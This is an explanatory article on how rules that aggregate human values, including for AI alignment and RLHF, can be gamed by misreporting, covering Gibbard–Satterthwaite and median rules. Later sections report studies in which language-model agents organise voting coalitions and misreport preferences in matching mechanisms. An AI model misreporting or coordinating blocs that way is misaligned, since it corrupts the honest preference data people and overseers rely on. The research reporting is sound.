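# Strategic misreporting and the manipulation of rules for aggregating human values

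## What it means to game a rule that combines people's values

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes many people's values or preferences and returns one choice, or one set of values, to act on. Every election uses one. Writers on artificial intelligence have proposed using such rules to make a powerful AI act on some combination of everyone's values instead of the values of the people who built it. Anyone the AI affects would then have a reason to influence the combination. Manipulation is any act that changes a rule's input or design so that the result suits the actor better. Misreporting, the kind that theorists have studied most, means misstating one's preferences to get a result one prefers.

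Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe AI alignment as the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a collective decision. Alignment needs social choice theory only when an AI's actions affect many people who disagree. It then faces an old problem in voting, that honest voters sometimes do worse than dishonest ones.

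### Why follow an aggregate

The obvious alternative is for an AI's makers to choose its values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) openly sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic, an AI company, intends for its Claude models. Objections to this practice grow with the power of the system. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) held that the programmers of a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to settle the future of humankind, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI would act on the wishes humanity would agree on after more knowledge and reflection. If a superintelligence will serve only its makers, every group has a reason to try to be the one that makes it, and Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people alive today a motive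 to fight over the AI's starting rule.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, collects the arguments for following society's aggregate values and finds most of them weak. He argues that designers cannot avoid ethical questions by passing them to society, because somebody must still decide how to aggregate people's values. The appeal to the wisdom of crowds needs a standard for what counts as a wiser result, and using the crowd's own verdict as that standard would be circular. Baum does keep a weaker version of the argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, are more hopeful. They expect wider input to make a system fairer, reduce the chance of missing something important, and win the system broader acceptance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)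 states the position most plainly, as one of the assumptions it challenges: an AI that answers to many people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Present-day AI systems already combine people's preferences to some extent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a scoring model on the comparisons and then train the AI to score well. The method treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people really disagree, fitting one score to all of them aggregates their preferences, even if the developers don't think of it as a vote.

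How hard people will try to game a rule depends on what it controls. A rule that sets a chatbot's tone is worth little effort, but Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that the extreme power of a superintelligence could drive states to extreme measures, including killing, to tilt the values it follows. This cuts against Yudkowsky's hope, because a promise to count everyone gives every faction a motive to manipulate the count, even though it weakens the motive to seize the machine.

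People sometimes manipulate these rules even when the stakes are low. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and in 2016 some of them taught it obscenities. Baum interprets this as an accidental aggregation rule that let people vote as often as they liked, so a vocal minority outweighed the many who didn't want Tay to learn obscenities. The people who label training data may have subtler reasons to interfere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers. It bases this claim on a formal result about their incentives, which is weaker evidence than documented cases of labellers answering strategically.

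### An election over three charters

Suppose that 100 people must choose a charter for a governing AI. Charter A puts economic growth first, charter C puts the protection of nature first, and charter B balances the two. Their honest rankings are these:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | B | A |

The group uses plurality voting, in which each person names one charter and the charter with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 votes to 35 for B and 20 for C, and the twenty supporters of C get the charter they like least. If those twenty all vote for B instead, B beats A by 55 votes to 45. By misreporting their preferences, they get their second choice instead of their third.

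*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes self-serving misreports as leaving other people worse off, and here the 45 supporters of A lose their favourite. Yet it is hard to call the new result worse for the group, because 55 of the 100 voters rank A last. In a head-to-head contest, B would beat A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20. The misreport corrected for a defect of plurality voting, which ignores everything on a ballot below the first choice.

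Strategic misreporting distorts the information in the ballots. A reader of the second tally would conclude that nobody in the group puts nature first, when a fifth of them do. In an ordinary election, this matters little once the winner takes office. But an AI that treats ballots as evidence of what people value, and uses them to decide questions that no ballot mentioned, would carry the error into all of those decisions. Conitzer and colleagues point out that once people vote strategically, nobody can take votes or feedback at face value.

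The manoeuvre also requires enough voters to take part, and each needs some idea of how the others will vote. Eleven of the twenty are enough to elect B, by 46 to 45, but nine are too few. A group misled by a bad poll could desert C in a year when C might have won. Ignorance of other people's preferences, or of the rule itself, can therefore weaken the temptation to misreport. Conitzer and colleagues decline to rely on such ignorance, for the same reason that engineers don't rely on secrecy for computer security.

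### Strategyproof rules

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. "Incentive-compatible" has the same meaning here. In symbols, write *f* for the rule, *v* for one person's true preferences, *r* for any other report that person might make, *w* for the reports of everyone else, and *u* for how good a result is by that person's true preferences. The rule is strategyproof if, for every person and every possible *v*, *r* and *w*,

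*u*(*f*(*v*, *w*)) ≥ *u*(*f*(*r*, *w*)).

Wojtowicz and colleagues state this condition in terms of expected values so that it also covers rules that involve chance. Because the condition must hold for every *w*, an honest report under a strategyproof rule is always at least as good for the voter as any other, so the voter doesn't need polls or guesses about anyone else.

Plurality fails the test, as the choice of a single voter shows. Suppose ten supporters of C have already switched to B, so A and B are tied at 45 votes each, and a coin toss will break the tie. If an eleventh supporter of C votes honestly, A has an even chance of winning, but if she votes for B, B is certain to win.

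A strategyproof rule can still be unfair. A dictatorial rule, which always picks one fixed person's favourite option, is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and no one else's report affects the result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that few other rules are strategyproof when people rank three or more options. Methods that train AI on preferences face the same difficulty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes strict strategyproofness as typically too restrictive for them and instead proposes a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

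A rule is manipulable if it can reward people for misstating their rankings. Manipulability differs from the problem Kenneth Arrow posed in 1951, which takes people's rankings as given and asks for a rule that combines them into one consistent collective ranking. Conitzer and colleagues recount Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can do this while meeting a few plausible conditions. The Stanford course chapter *Aggregation* separates rules that rank every option from rules that only pick a winner. A rule that only picks a winner has no collective ranking to keep consistent, but it can still be manipulable.

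### Reading wishes instead of ballots

The rule described so far combines stated preferences, which people express through ballots, ratings or comparisons. Some proposals would instead have it combine extrapolated preferences, meaning the AI's estimate of what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky explains the difference with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in an ordinary sense he wants box B, and a helper who knew the facts and handed him box A would not be helping him.

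Fred is mistaken and the twenty supporters of C are lying, but an AI that could see what people want, rather than only what they say, might correct both. It would see that the twenty want C, so a false ballot would gain them nothing. If it then applied plurality to everyone's true first choices, it would adopt A, the charter that most of the hundred like least. Knowing everyone's preferences accurately does not fix a poor rule. The twenty would still have the same reason to want a different result, but they would have to get it by some means other than the ballot.

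### Four things a person can change

Besides changing the report, a person can try to change the values behind it, the list of people who count, or the rule. Each can turn the charter election from A to B, and each corresponds to one of three choices that, in Baum's analysis, the designer of any such system has to make: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what each of those people values), and aggregation (how to combine the results).

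| What changes | How B wins the charter election | Baum's design choice |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Eleven supporters of C vote for B while still preferring C | Measurement |
| The values behind it | Eleven supporters of C come to prefer B and vote for it honestly | Measurement |
| Who counts | Eleven supporters of A lose their votes, which leaves A with 34 against 35 for B | Standing |
| The rule | A runoff between the two leading charters replaces plurality, and B wins it by 55 to 45 | Aggregation |

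A false report and a changed mind both fall under measurement because they produce identical ballots. A better instrument, such as an AI that infers what people really want, could detect the eleven who lied but not the eleven who changed their minds, since the second group now want what they say they want. Their change may also be innocent. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include argument and the teaching of ethics as well as propaganda and forced assimilation, and he accepts that some of it is good. People can also deliberately change their own values to shift the aggregate, which is called self-modification.

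The choice of method for measuring people's values can settle the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her conduct will speed, and one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. Either result could be defended as her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the rates ranged from minus 6 per cent a year to infinity. Differences in what the studies asked about explain part of that range, but much of it appears to come from how researchers measured the rates. A designer who wanted an AI to neglect the future, or to favour it, could pick a respectable method that gave the desired answer.

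A designer can also manipulate the result by choosing whose values count. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and most elections leave children out. Whether to leave them out when setting an AI's values is an ethical question with defensible answers on both sides, so a designer can pick the answer that produces a preferred result and defend it on principle. The choice of aggregation method gives the designer similar freedom. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 rankings of three options from which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. Even if all 23 people report their rankings honestly, the person who chooses among those methods can determine which option wins.

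Strategyproofness protects against only one kind of manipulation, false reporting. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their values, assuming that those values, the list of voters and the rule itself stay fixed. Under a dictatorial rule, for example, nobody gains by lying, but everyone has a reason to win over the dictator or to influence who becomes dictator.

Baum argues that letting the AI work out whom to count and how only moves the decision back a step, because the AI would need an initial list of people to consult and an initial way of consulting them. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise hold that aggregating society's views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than removing them. Democracies have faced the same problem in deciding who gets to vote on who gets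 to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them.

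## Ranked ballots and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Plurality voting gave the twenty supporters of charter C a reason to lie because it ignores everything on a ballot below the first choice. An obvious fix is to ask voters for a full ranking and count all of it. The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count, proposed by the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. With three options, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, and the option with the most points wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that RLHF, the training of AI models on human comparisons, amounts to a Borda count.

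### A false ballot under the Borda count

Suppose five people choose among A, B and C, with ties broken alphabetically. Three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Ballots | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One supporter of A reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three supporters of A report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
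| All three do so, and both supporters of B report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The lone misreporter moves B, her favourite's main rival, to the bottom of her ballot, which election theorists call burying. She gives up less than a tactical voter under plurality, because she can hurt the rival and still rank her favourite first. The last row of the table shows the danger when all three supporters of A bury B. The supporters of B can then no longer elect B, so they put their second choice first to stop A, and C wins although all five voters prefer B to C.

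Borda's critics pointed out this weakness in his lifetime. According to lecture slides by Nisarg Shah, Borda replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) cites James Green-Armytage's comparison of eight voting systems on five forms of manipulation. All eight were somewhat manipulable, and the Borda count was the worst.

### What the theorem states

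Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no better design will remove the problem. Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a single winner. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states it in a form that comes to this. Suppose that

- the ballots alone fix the winner, with no element of chance;
- voters may submit any ranking of the options;
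- there are at least three options, and each of them wins for some set of ballots;
- the rule is strategyproof.

Then the rule is dictatorial: one fixed voter always gets her first choice.

The theorem fails without the condition that at least three options can win. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof and treats everyone equally, since a voter who lies can only help the option she likes less. A rule that always picks the same option is also strategyproof, but only that option can win. The theorem also depends on voters being free to submit any ranking, so the usual way around it is to find questions on which people's preferences follow a known pattern.

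Allowing ties does not help much. Endriss describes a later theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz about rules that may return several tied winners. Under such rules, voters must compare sets of winners. An optimist judges a set by the best option in it and a pessimist by the worst. If there are at least three options, each can win outright, and neither type of voter can ever gain by lying, then there is one particular voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

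A rule counts as manipulable if even one voter in one possible election could get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking. The theorem does not establish how often such elections occur, how hard a useful lie is to find, or whether voters would lie in practice.

### Why one voter ends up in control

*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) gives a proof that takes patience but no mathematical background. It first shows that a strategyproof rule must respond to ballots in a very regular way. It then changes the ballots step by step to show that one voter always decides the outcome. We call the options X, Y and Z. Any others can be placed directly behind Z on every ballot below without changing the argument.

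A strategyproof rule must be monotonic, meaning that if X wins and voters then change their ballots without moving X below any option they had ranked it above, X still wins. Suppose one voter makes such a change and Y wins instead. Her old ballot must rank X above Y, or a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. The new ballot must then also rank X above Y, so a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the old one. This contradicts strategyproofness, so X must still win. The same argument, applied to one voter at a time, covers changes by any number of voters.

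Monotonicity has two useful consequences. First, X wins if every voter ranks it at the top. Some set of ballots elects X, and X still wins if every voter moves it to the top and reorders the rest in any way. Second, Y cannot win if every voter ranks Z above Y. If Y did win, it would still win after every voter moved Z to the top, because Y would not have dropped below anything new. But Z would then be at the top of every ballot and would have to win.

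Now suppose every ballot reads X, Z, Y, so that X wins. We go through the voters in order, changing each ballot first to X, Y, Z and then to Y, X, Z. By the end Y is first on every ballot and wins, so at some point the winner stops being X. The first change to a ballot cannot cause this, because it leaves X on top, so it must happen when some voter swaps X and Y. The new winner must be Y, because the swap does not move Z past anything, and if Z won after it, Z would have won before it too. We call the voter who makes this swap the pivot. The first two rows of the table show the ballots just before and just after the swap.

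| Stage | Voters before the pivot | The pivot | Voters after the pivot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y | X |
| 2 | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z | X, Z, Y | Y |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | X, Y, Z | Z, X, Y | X |
| 4 | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y | Z, X, Y | X |
| 5 | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y | Z, Y, X | X |

To get from stage 2 to stage 3, everyone except the pivot first moves X below Z. Y has not dropped on any ballot, so Y still wins. The pivot then moves X back above Y. As before, swapping these two neighbours can only keep Y as the winner or make X the winner. If Y still won, it would also win at stage 1, where it ranks above exactly the same options on every ballot. But X wins at stage 1, so X must win at stage 3.

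In stage 4, the pivot and the voters before her swap Y and Z. X still wins because it has not dropped below any alternative on any ballot. In stage 5, the voters after the pivot swap X and Y one at a time. Each swap either leaves X as the winner or makes Y the winner, and Y cannot win because every ballot ranks Z above Y. So X wins at stage 5, although everyone except the pivot ranks it last.

The other voters cannot rank X any lower than last, so by monotonicity X wins whenever the pivot ranks it first, whatever anyone else does. By the same argument, each option has a voter who can secure it by ranking it first. These voters must all be the same person. If one voter could secure X and another Y, the first could rank X first while the second ranked Y first, and both options would have to win.

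The proof uses every assumption. Strategyproofness gives monotonicity, and the assumption that every option can win gives the result for unanimous ballots. Because voters may submit any ranking, the rule must handle all five stages. Without a third option, there would be no Z to keep Y from winning at stage 5. A rule that used chance would have no single winner to follow from one stage to the next. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) derives the theorem from Arrow's theorem in a proof that a computer checks line by line, which guards against errors in the reasoning.

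### Acts other than ballots

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result about voting as a special case of a theorem about game forms. A game form is any rule that maps the acts several people choose to an outcome. The acts can be ballots, but they can also be purchases, protests, ratings or everyday behavior observed by a machine, so a designer cannot escape the theorem by abolishing ballots.

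*Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) defines a game form *g* as a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of acts, one from each person *i*'s set *S*ᵢ of possible acts. An act is dominant for someone if it serves her at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant act, whatever their preferences. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, someone who can bring about any of the outcomes regardless of what the others do.

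This follows from the voting theorem by a short argument. If a game form is straightforward, it can be turned into a voting rule that asks for each person's ranking and performs her dominant act for her. Nobody can gain by lying to this rule, so it must have a dictator, who also controls the original game form. Gibbard's own proof used Arrow's theorem instead. For each pair of options, he asked which would win if everyone moved that pair to the top of their preferences. He built a collective ranking from the answers and showed that it meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that forbids a dictator.

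In a game form, acts are not in themselves honest or dishonest. Buying a bicycle, for example, is not a true or false statement about transport policy until somebody decides which preference the purchase stands for. Vlek shows formally that manipulation is defined only once a further function specifies which act honestly expresses each preference. The root of the difficulty is that, unless there is a dictator, somebody's best act sometimes depends on what other people do. She can then gain from guessing, spying or making deals, whether or not any act counts as a lie. An AI that inferred people's values from their conduct by a fixed formula would be a game form in this sense. So would an AI that read minds, if people could change what it read.

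### Rules that use chance

Lotteries avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only to a limited extent. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that use ballots to assign each option a probability of winning. Under such a rule, a voter must compare lotteries, and her comparison depends on how strongly she prefers one option to another. Gibbard therefore called a rule strategyproof only if, for any utilities that fit a voter's true ranking, she cannot raise her expected utility by misreporting that ranking.

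He offered some examples that pass the test and called them "unattractive". One, random dictatorship, draws a single ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the charter election, drawing a ballot would give A a 45 per cent chance, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. Drawing two options would give B a two-thirds chance, C one third and A none, because B beats both of the others head to head and C beats A by 55 to 45.

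Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a lottery over schemes in which only one voter has any influence and schemes that each limit the result to a fixed pair of options. If we add the mild requirement that a rule never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only lotteries over dictators remain. Drawing two options fails this requirement because the draw may leave out an option that everyone prefers to both.

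If the rule must also never produce a lottery that everyone would exchange for a different one, the only option left is a single fixed dictator. To see why, suppose two voters each give their own favourite 10, the other's favourite 0 and a compromise 9. A coin toss between the favourites is worth 5 to each voter, so both would rather have the compromise for certain.

Gibbard found one exception to the theorem, which arises when voters may declare themselves indifferent between options. A fixed dictator chooses first, and a "prime henchman" chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally well. This scheme is strategyproof, but it gives everyone else little say. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) extended the analysis from ballots to acts of any kind, provided that each person has finitely many to choose from. The same two sorts of scheme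 are again the only ingredients.

### Reporting how much one cares

Rankings leave out the strength of people's preferences. Under range voting, each voter instead scores every option, and the option with the highest total wins. Arrow's theorem does not apply to range voting because it concerns only rankings, but Gibbard's theorem does, since it covers any kind of ballot.

Suppose the five voters in the Borda example score the options from 0 to 10. The three supporters of A give A 10, B 4 and C 0. The two supporters of B give B 10, C 5 and A 0. B wins by 32 points to 30. If one supporter of A lowers her score for B from 4 to 1, B falls to 29 and A wins. Her ballot still lists the options in their true order, so she has lied only about the sizes of the gaps between them. This kind of lie is harder to expose than a false order because there is no agreed unit for comparing one person's 4 with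 another's.

Scores help when people answer honestly, because they can show, as rankings cannot, that a minority cares deeply about something to which the majority is nearly indifferent. But a rule that gives weight to intensity also gives people a reason to exaggerate it. Some auctions avoid this problem by charging bidders. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. These auctions escape Gibbard's theorem because bidders' preferences are restricted, in that every bidder would rather pay less. Preferences about an AI's values have no such built-in pattern, and charging for influence over those values would favour the rich.

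### Is a useful lie too hard to find?

One reply to the theorem is that voters may be unable to work out which lies would help them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of this question in 1989. Later work showed that finding a successful manipulation of the single transferable vote is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case as the number of options grows. With one winner, the single transferable vote is instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round and transfers its ballots to their next choices. Endriss adds that this defence fails for most voting rules and that its practical value is debatable, especially where it depends on a large number of options.

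Finding a profitable lie is easy when there are few options. Five options allow only 120 rankings, so a voter who knows the other ballots can try them all. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, use this brute-force search to identify every profitable lie in their test elections. Computing strategies has also proved feasible in real elections with more candidates. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) computed campaign strategies for 106 ranked-choice contests, 54 in New York City in 2021 and 52 in Alaska in 2024. These strategies involve adding ballots, which is a different task from altering one voter's ranking. Some New York campaigns could have won with the fewest added ballots by bringing in ballots for another candidate to change the order of elimination. Such indirect strategies appeared in 11 of the New York contests and none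 of the Alaskan ones, and in no contest when the study limited added ballots to 20 per cent or less.

Lack of information hinders manipulation more than lack of computing power does. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Given various kinds of partial information about how the others would vote, the networks still learned to exploit Borda. They mostly failed against instant runoff, although a manipulator with full information can gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The two least manipulable methods overall always elect an option that beats every other head to head, if there is one.

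Voters do have some information, however. Under plurality, *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) notes, a voter needs only the current totals to know whether a tactical vote would help, and opinion polls supply rough totals. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as the reasons why people who could manipulate a vote do not. Readily available advice from AI models weakens the effect of ignorance and stupidity. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) observes that voters can increasingly ask chatbots for advice. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers asked Google's model which party in Germany's 2025 election best fitted each respondent's views on three issues. A voter could as easily give the model opinion polls and ask which ballot would help her most.

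### Is the opportunity too rare?

The theorem leaves open how often a voter can gain by lying, and such opportunities might be too rare to matter. Quantitative versions estimate their frequency by assuming that voters pick their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely. For three options, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved in 2008 that if a rule treats the options alike and is far from dictatorial, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability that is not negligible. Later authors extended the result to more options and dropped the requirement of equal treatment. The guaranteed probability falls as an inverse power of the number of voters, so it can be very small in a large election, but opportunities cannot become exponentially rare unless the rule is close to a dictatorship.

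These theorems give only a lower bound, and the true frequency may be much higher. Real preferences are also not random. People who agree on one question tend to agree on others, which can make close contests either more or less common. Averages over hypothetical elections are also a poor guide to a decision that humanity might make only once. If the choice of an AI's values happened to be close, as the charter election is, it would not help that most other elections were not close.

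### Does one vote among billions matter?

A single ballot usually has a tiny chance of changing the result of a vast election. If eight billion people each toss a fair coin to choose between two options, the probability of an exact tie is about one in 110,000. If the coin favours one option even slightly, at 50.1 per cent, the probability is practically zero. A single voter would then have little reason to lie or to tell the truth, since neither ballot is likely to affect the outcome.

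Groups face different odds from single voters. In the fair-coin election, the margin of victory is typically on the order of the square root of the number of voters, or about 90,000 for eight billion voters. A bloc several times that size could usually change the result, and a much smaller one rarely could. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that the same threshold applies to a wide family of voting rules when voters choose independently. In practice, opinions lean one way and the margin is some percentage of the electorate, so a bloc would have to be correspondingly larger. States, churches and political parties are large enough. An AI assistant that gave millions of people the same tactical advice could also create a bloc, even if those people never met.

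Language models already try to organise blocs when they vote among themselves. In transcripts from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), model agents elect a leader after the experimenters tell each one which family of models it belongs to. By the ninth round, one agent was counting the votes of rival coalitions. It told an independent candidate to "stop splintering the vote" and sought the support of another agent whose vote could decide the election. The agents had no values at stake that could be compared with their votes, so the transcripts are evidence that they coordinated but not that they lied.

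### How many people vote strategically

Researchers can seldom observe a voter's true preferences, which makes false ballots hard to count. Germany's elections help with this problem because each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. Someone who supports a small party may have good reason to vote for the party but not for its local candidate, if that candidate has no chance of winning. Spenkuch (2013) used these incentives in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* and estimated that about 35 per cent of voters abandon their favourite candidate when that candidate is out of contention. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) derives a higher figure from another study of the 2013 election, in which 57 per cent of those with an incentive to split their two votes did so.

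Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63 and 85 per cent of Japanese voters were strategic, meaning that they considered how their vote might affect the result. Only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite, because for most of them the honest vote was still the best one. Earlier studies had not separated being strategic from voting against one's true preference. Together, the Japanese figures imply that fewer than 4 per cent of all voters misreported their preference. The German figures are higher because they count only people with a reason to desert their favourite, so the low Japanese figure is not evidence that people vote honestly when misreporting would benefit them.

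Calculation alone does not explain why some voters desert their favourites. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, tested the German data against the theory that people vote to affect the result and the theory that they vote for the satisfaction of supporting their favourite. Neither theory could explain the main patterns.

Bassi ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of five people chose among four candidates by plurality, Borda or approval voting (in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable). In a laboratory, experimenters can assign preferences, so they know what an honest ballot would be. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) reports her finding that plurality was less manipulable than approval voting and gave better results for the group. The subjects were New York University students, so the finding may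 not carry over to a mass electorate.

Strategic voting may do more harm when only some voters do it. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) recounts a model by Chen and Yang of a primary election in which supporters of the opposing party may vote. These voters choose the most extreme candidate, who will be easiest to beat later. Society does worst when only they are strategic and best when everyone is, because the party's own supporters then respond by uniting behind a moderate. If this holds more widely, tactical advice is more dangerous when only some voters can get it.

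### Tests of language models

If people delegate their votes to AI agents, the agents' habits will matter as much as the voters' own. There is still little direct evidence about how such agents vote. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gives a model its assigned preferences, the voting rule and the ballots of four other voters, then checks whether the model finds a false ballot that gets it a better result than an honest one. Such a ballot exists in half of the 600 elections, so the benchmark can also detect models that misreport when it gains them nothing. The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. Where a beneficial false ballot exists, choosing a ballot at random finds one 22 per cent of the time.

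Researchers have also studied matching, in which agents rank schools or partners and a rule uses the rankings to assign them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models under the Boston mechanism, which gives each school's places first to the applicants who ranked it first and so rewards some false rankings. Agents with full information about the others gained by misreporting, and some left other agents worse off. Under a more complicated rule that also permits manipulation, misreporting often hurt the agents who did it. The researchers could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rule or had reasoned too cleverly about it.

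*Engineering Simplicity* tested four families of models under deferred acceptance, a matching rule for which honest reporting is the best strategy for the agents in the study. Models from all four families still misreported, as people do in experiments. Agents may therefore report falsely even under a strategyproof rule, which gives them no reason to lie.

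## Medians, issue-by-issue votes and random dictatorship

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but on some questions they use only some of the possible orders. In the charter election, A gives priority to growth, C gives priority to nature and B lies between them, and none of the hundred voters ranks B last. They seem to judge each charter by its distance from the balance they want. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has one favourite point, her peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

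If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is strategyproof and has no dictator. It orders the voters by their peaks and adopts the peak in the middle. In the charter election, the first 45 voters have their peak at A, the next 35 at B and the last 20 at C, so the rule elects B. The supporters of C therefore get B without having to lie, as they did under plurality.

### Why the median resists lies and the mean does not

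Suppose five people must decide what percentage of its effort an AI should spend on protecting nature, and their ideals are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The mean is 42 and the median is 30.

If the AI adopts the mean, the person who wants 60 should report 100, which raises the result to 50. The others can exaggerate too. Once no one gains by exaggerating further, three people report 0, two report 100, and the mean is 40. That is close to the honest mean, but the reports now show only whether each person wants a higher or lower number than the result.

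If the AI adopts the median, the same person changes nothing by reporting 100, because she is already above the middle. She could move the median only by reporting less than 30, which would pull it further from her ideal. A group also cannot lie together in a way that benefits every member. To push the median above 30, the group would need a member whose ideal is 30 or less to report more than 30, and that member would like the new result less.

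Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask each person only for her peak, treat everyone alike and never pick an option when everyone prefers another. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the voters' peaks and a set of fixed ballots, which must be fewer than the voters. With five voters, two fixed ballots at 0 and two at 100 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Four at 0 make the lowest peak win, so whoever sets the fixed ballots can give each voter a veto over any increase.

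Fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80 give a result of 40, the same as the mean after everyone had exaggerated. The two results match by design. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a research tradition that works out what result a procedure would produce if people reported strategically, then builds a rule that reaches the same result by asking people for their peaks. The new rule leaves the outcome unchanged but lets people answer honestly.

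On a line, using the median sacrifices little. It minimises the total distance between the result and people's ideals, which in the example is 120 points, compared with 132 for the mean of honest reports. But the median doesn't depend on how far above or below it each ideal lies, so the person at 90 has no more influence than she would have at 31.

### Values that do not fit on a line

The values of a governing AI may not lie on a line. Some people might think that a charter which half-protects nature is worse than either extreme. Suppose B is the compromise between charters A and C, and one voter ranks them A, C, B. A second voter's favorite is B and a third's is C. If the first voter honestly names A, the median is B, her last choice. If she names C, the median is C, her second choice. She gains by misreporting, so the guarantee against manipulation holds only if nobody has preferences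 like hers.

People also disagree about several things at once, and someone at one extreme on nature may be in the middle on personal liberty. Moulin thought his results would be difficult to extend to two dimensions. The obvious method is to take a separate median on each dimension. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti defined a version of single-peaked preferences for several dimensions in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, and proved that, if every option can win, all strategyproof rules for such preferences are generalised medians.

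Taking a separate median on each dimension can leave people farther from their ideals, in total, than necessary. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, studied people who judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal. The total distance under separate medians is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the smallest possible total, however many people and dimensions there are. Jia proved that no strategyproof rule that avoids chance can guarantee a lower ratio across all cases.

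The result also depends on how the designer divides the question into dimensions. Suppose one person wants neither of two policies, another wants only the first in full, and a third wants only the second in full. Taking the median on each policy separately gives neither policy. The designer could instead take the median of the two policies' total and the median of their difference (the first minus the second). The three people's totals are 0, 1 and 1, and their differences are 0, 1 and −1, so the median total is 1 and the median difference is 0, which means half of each policy. Both methods are strategyproof for people who judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideal.

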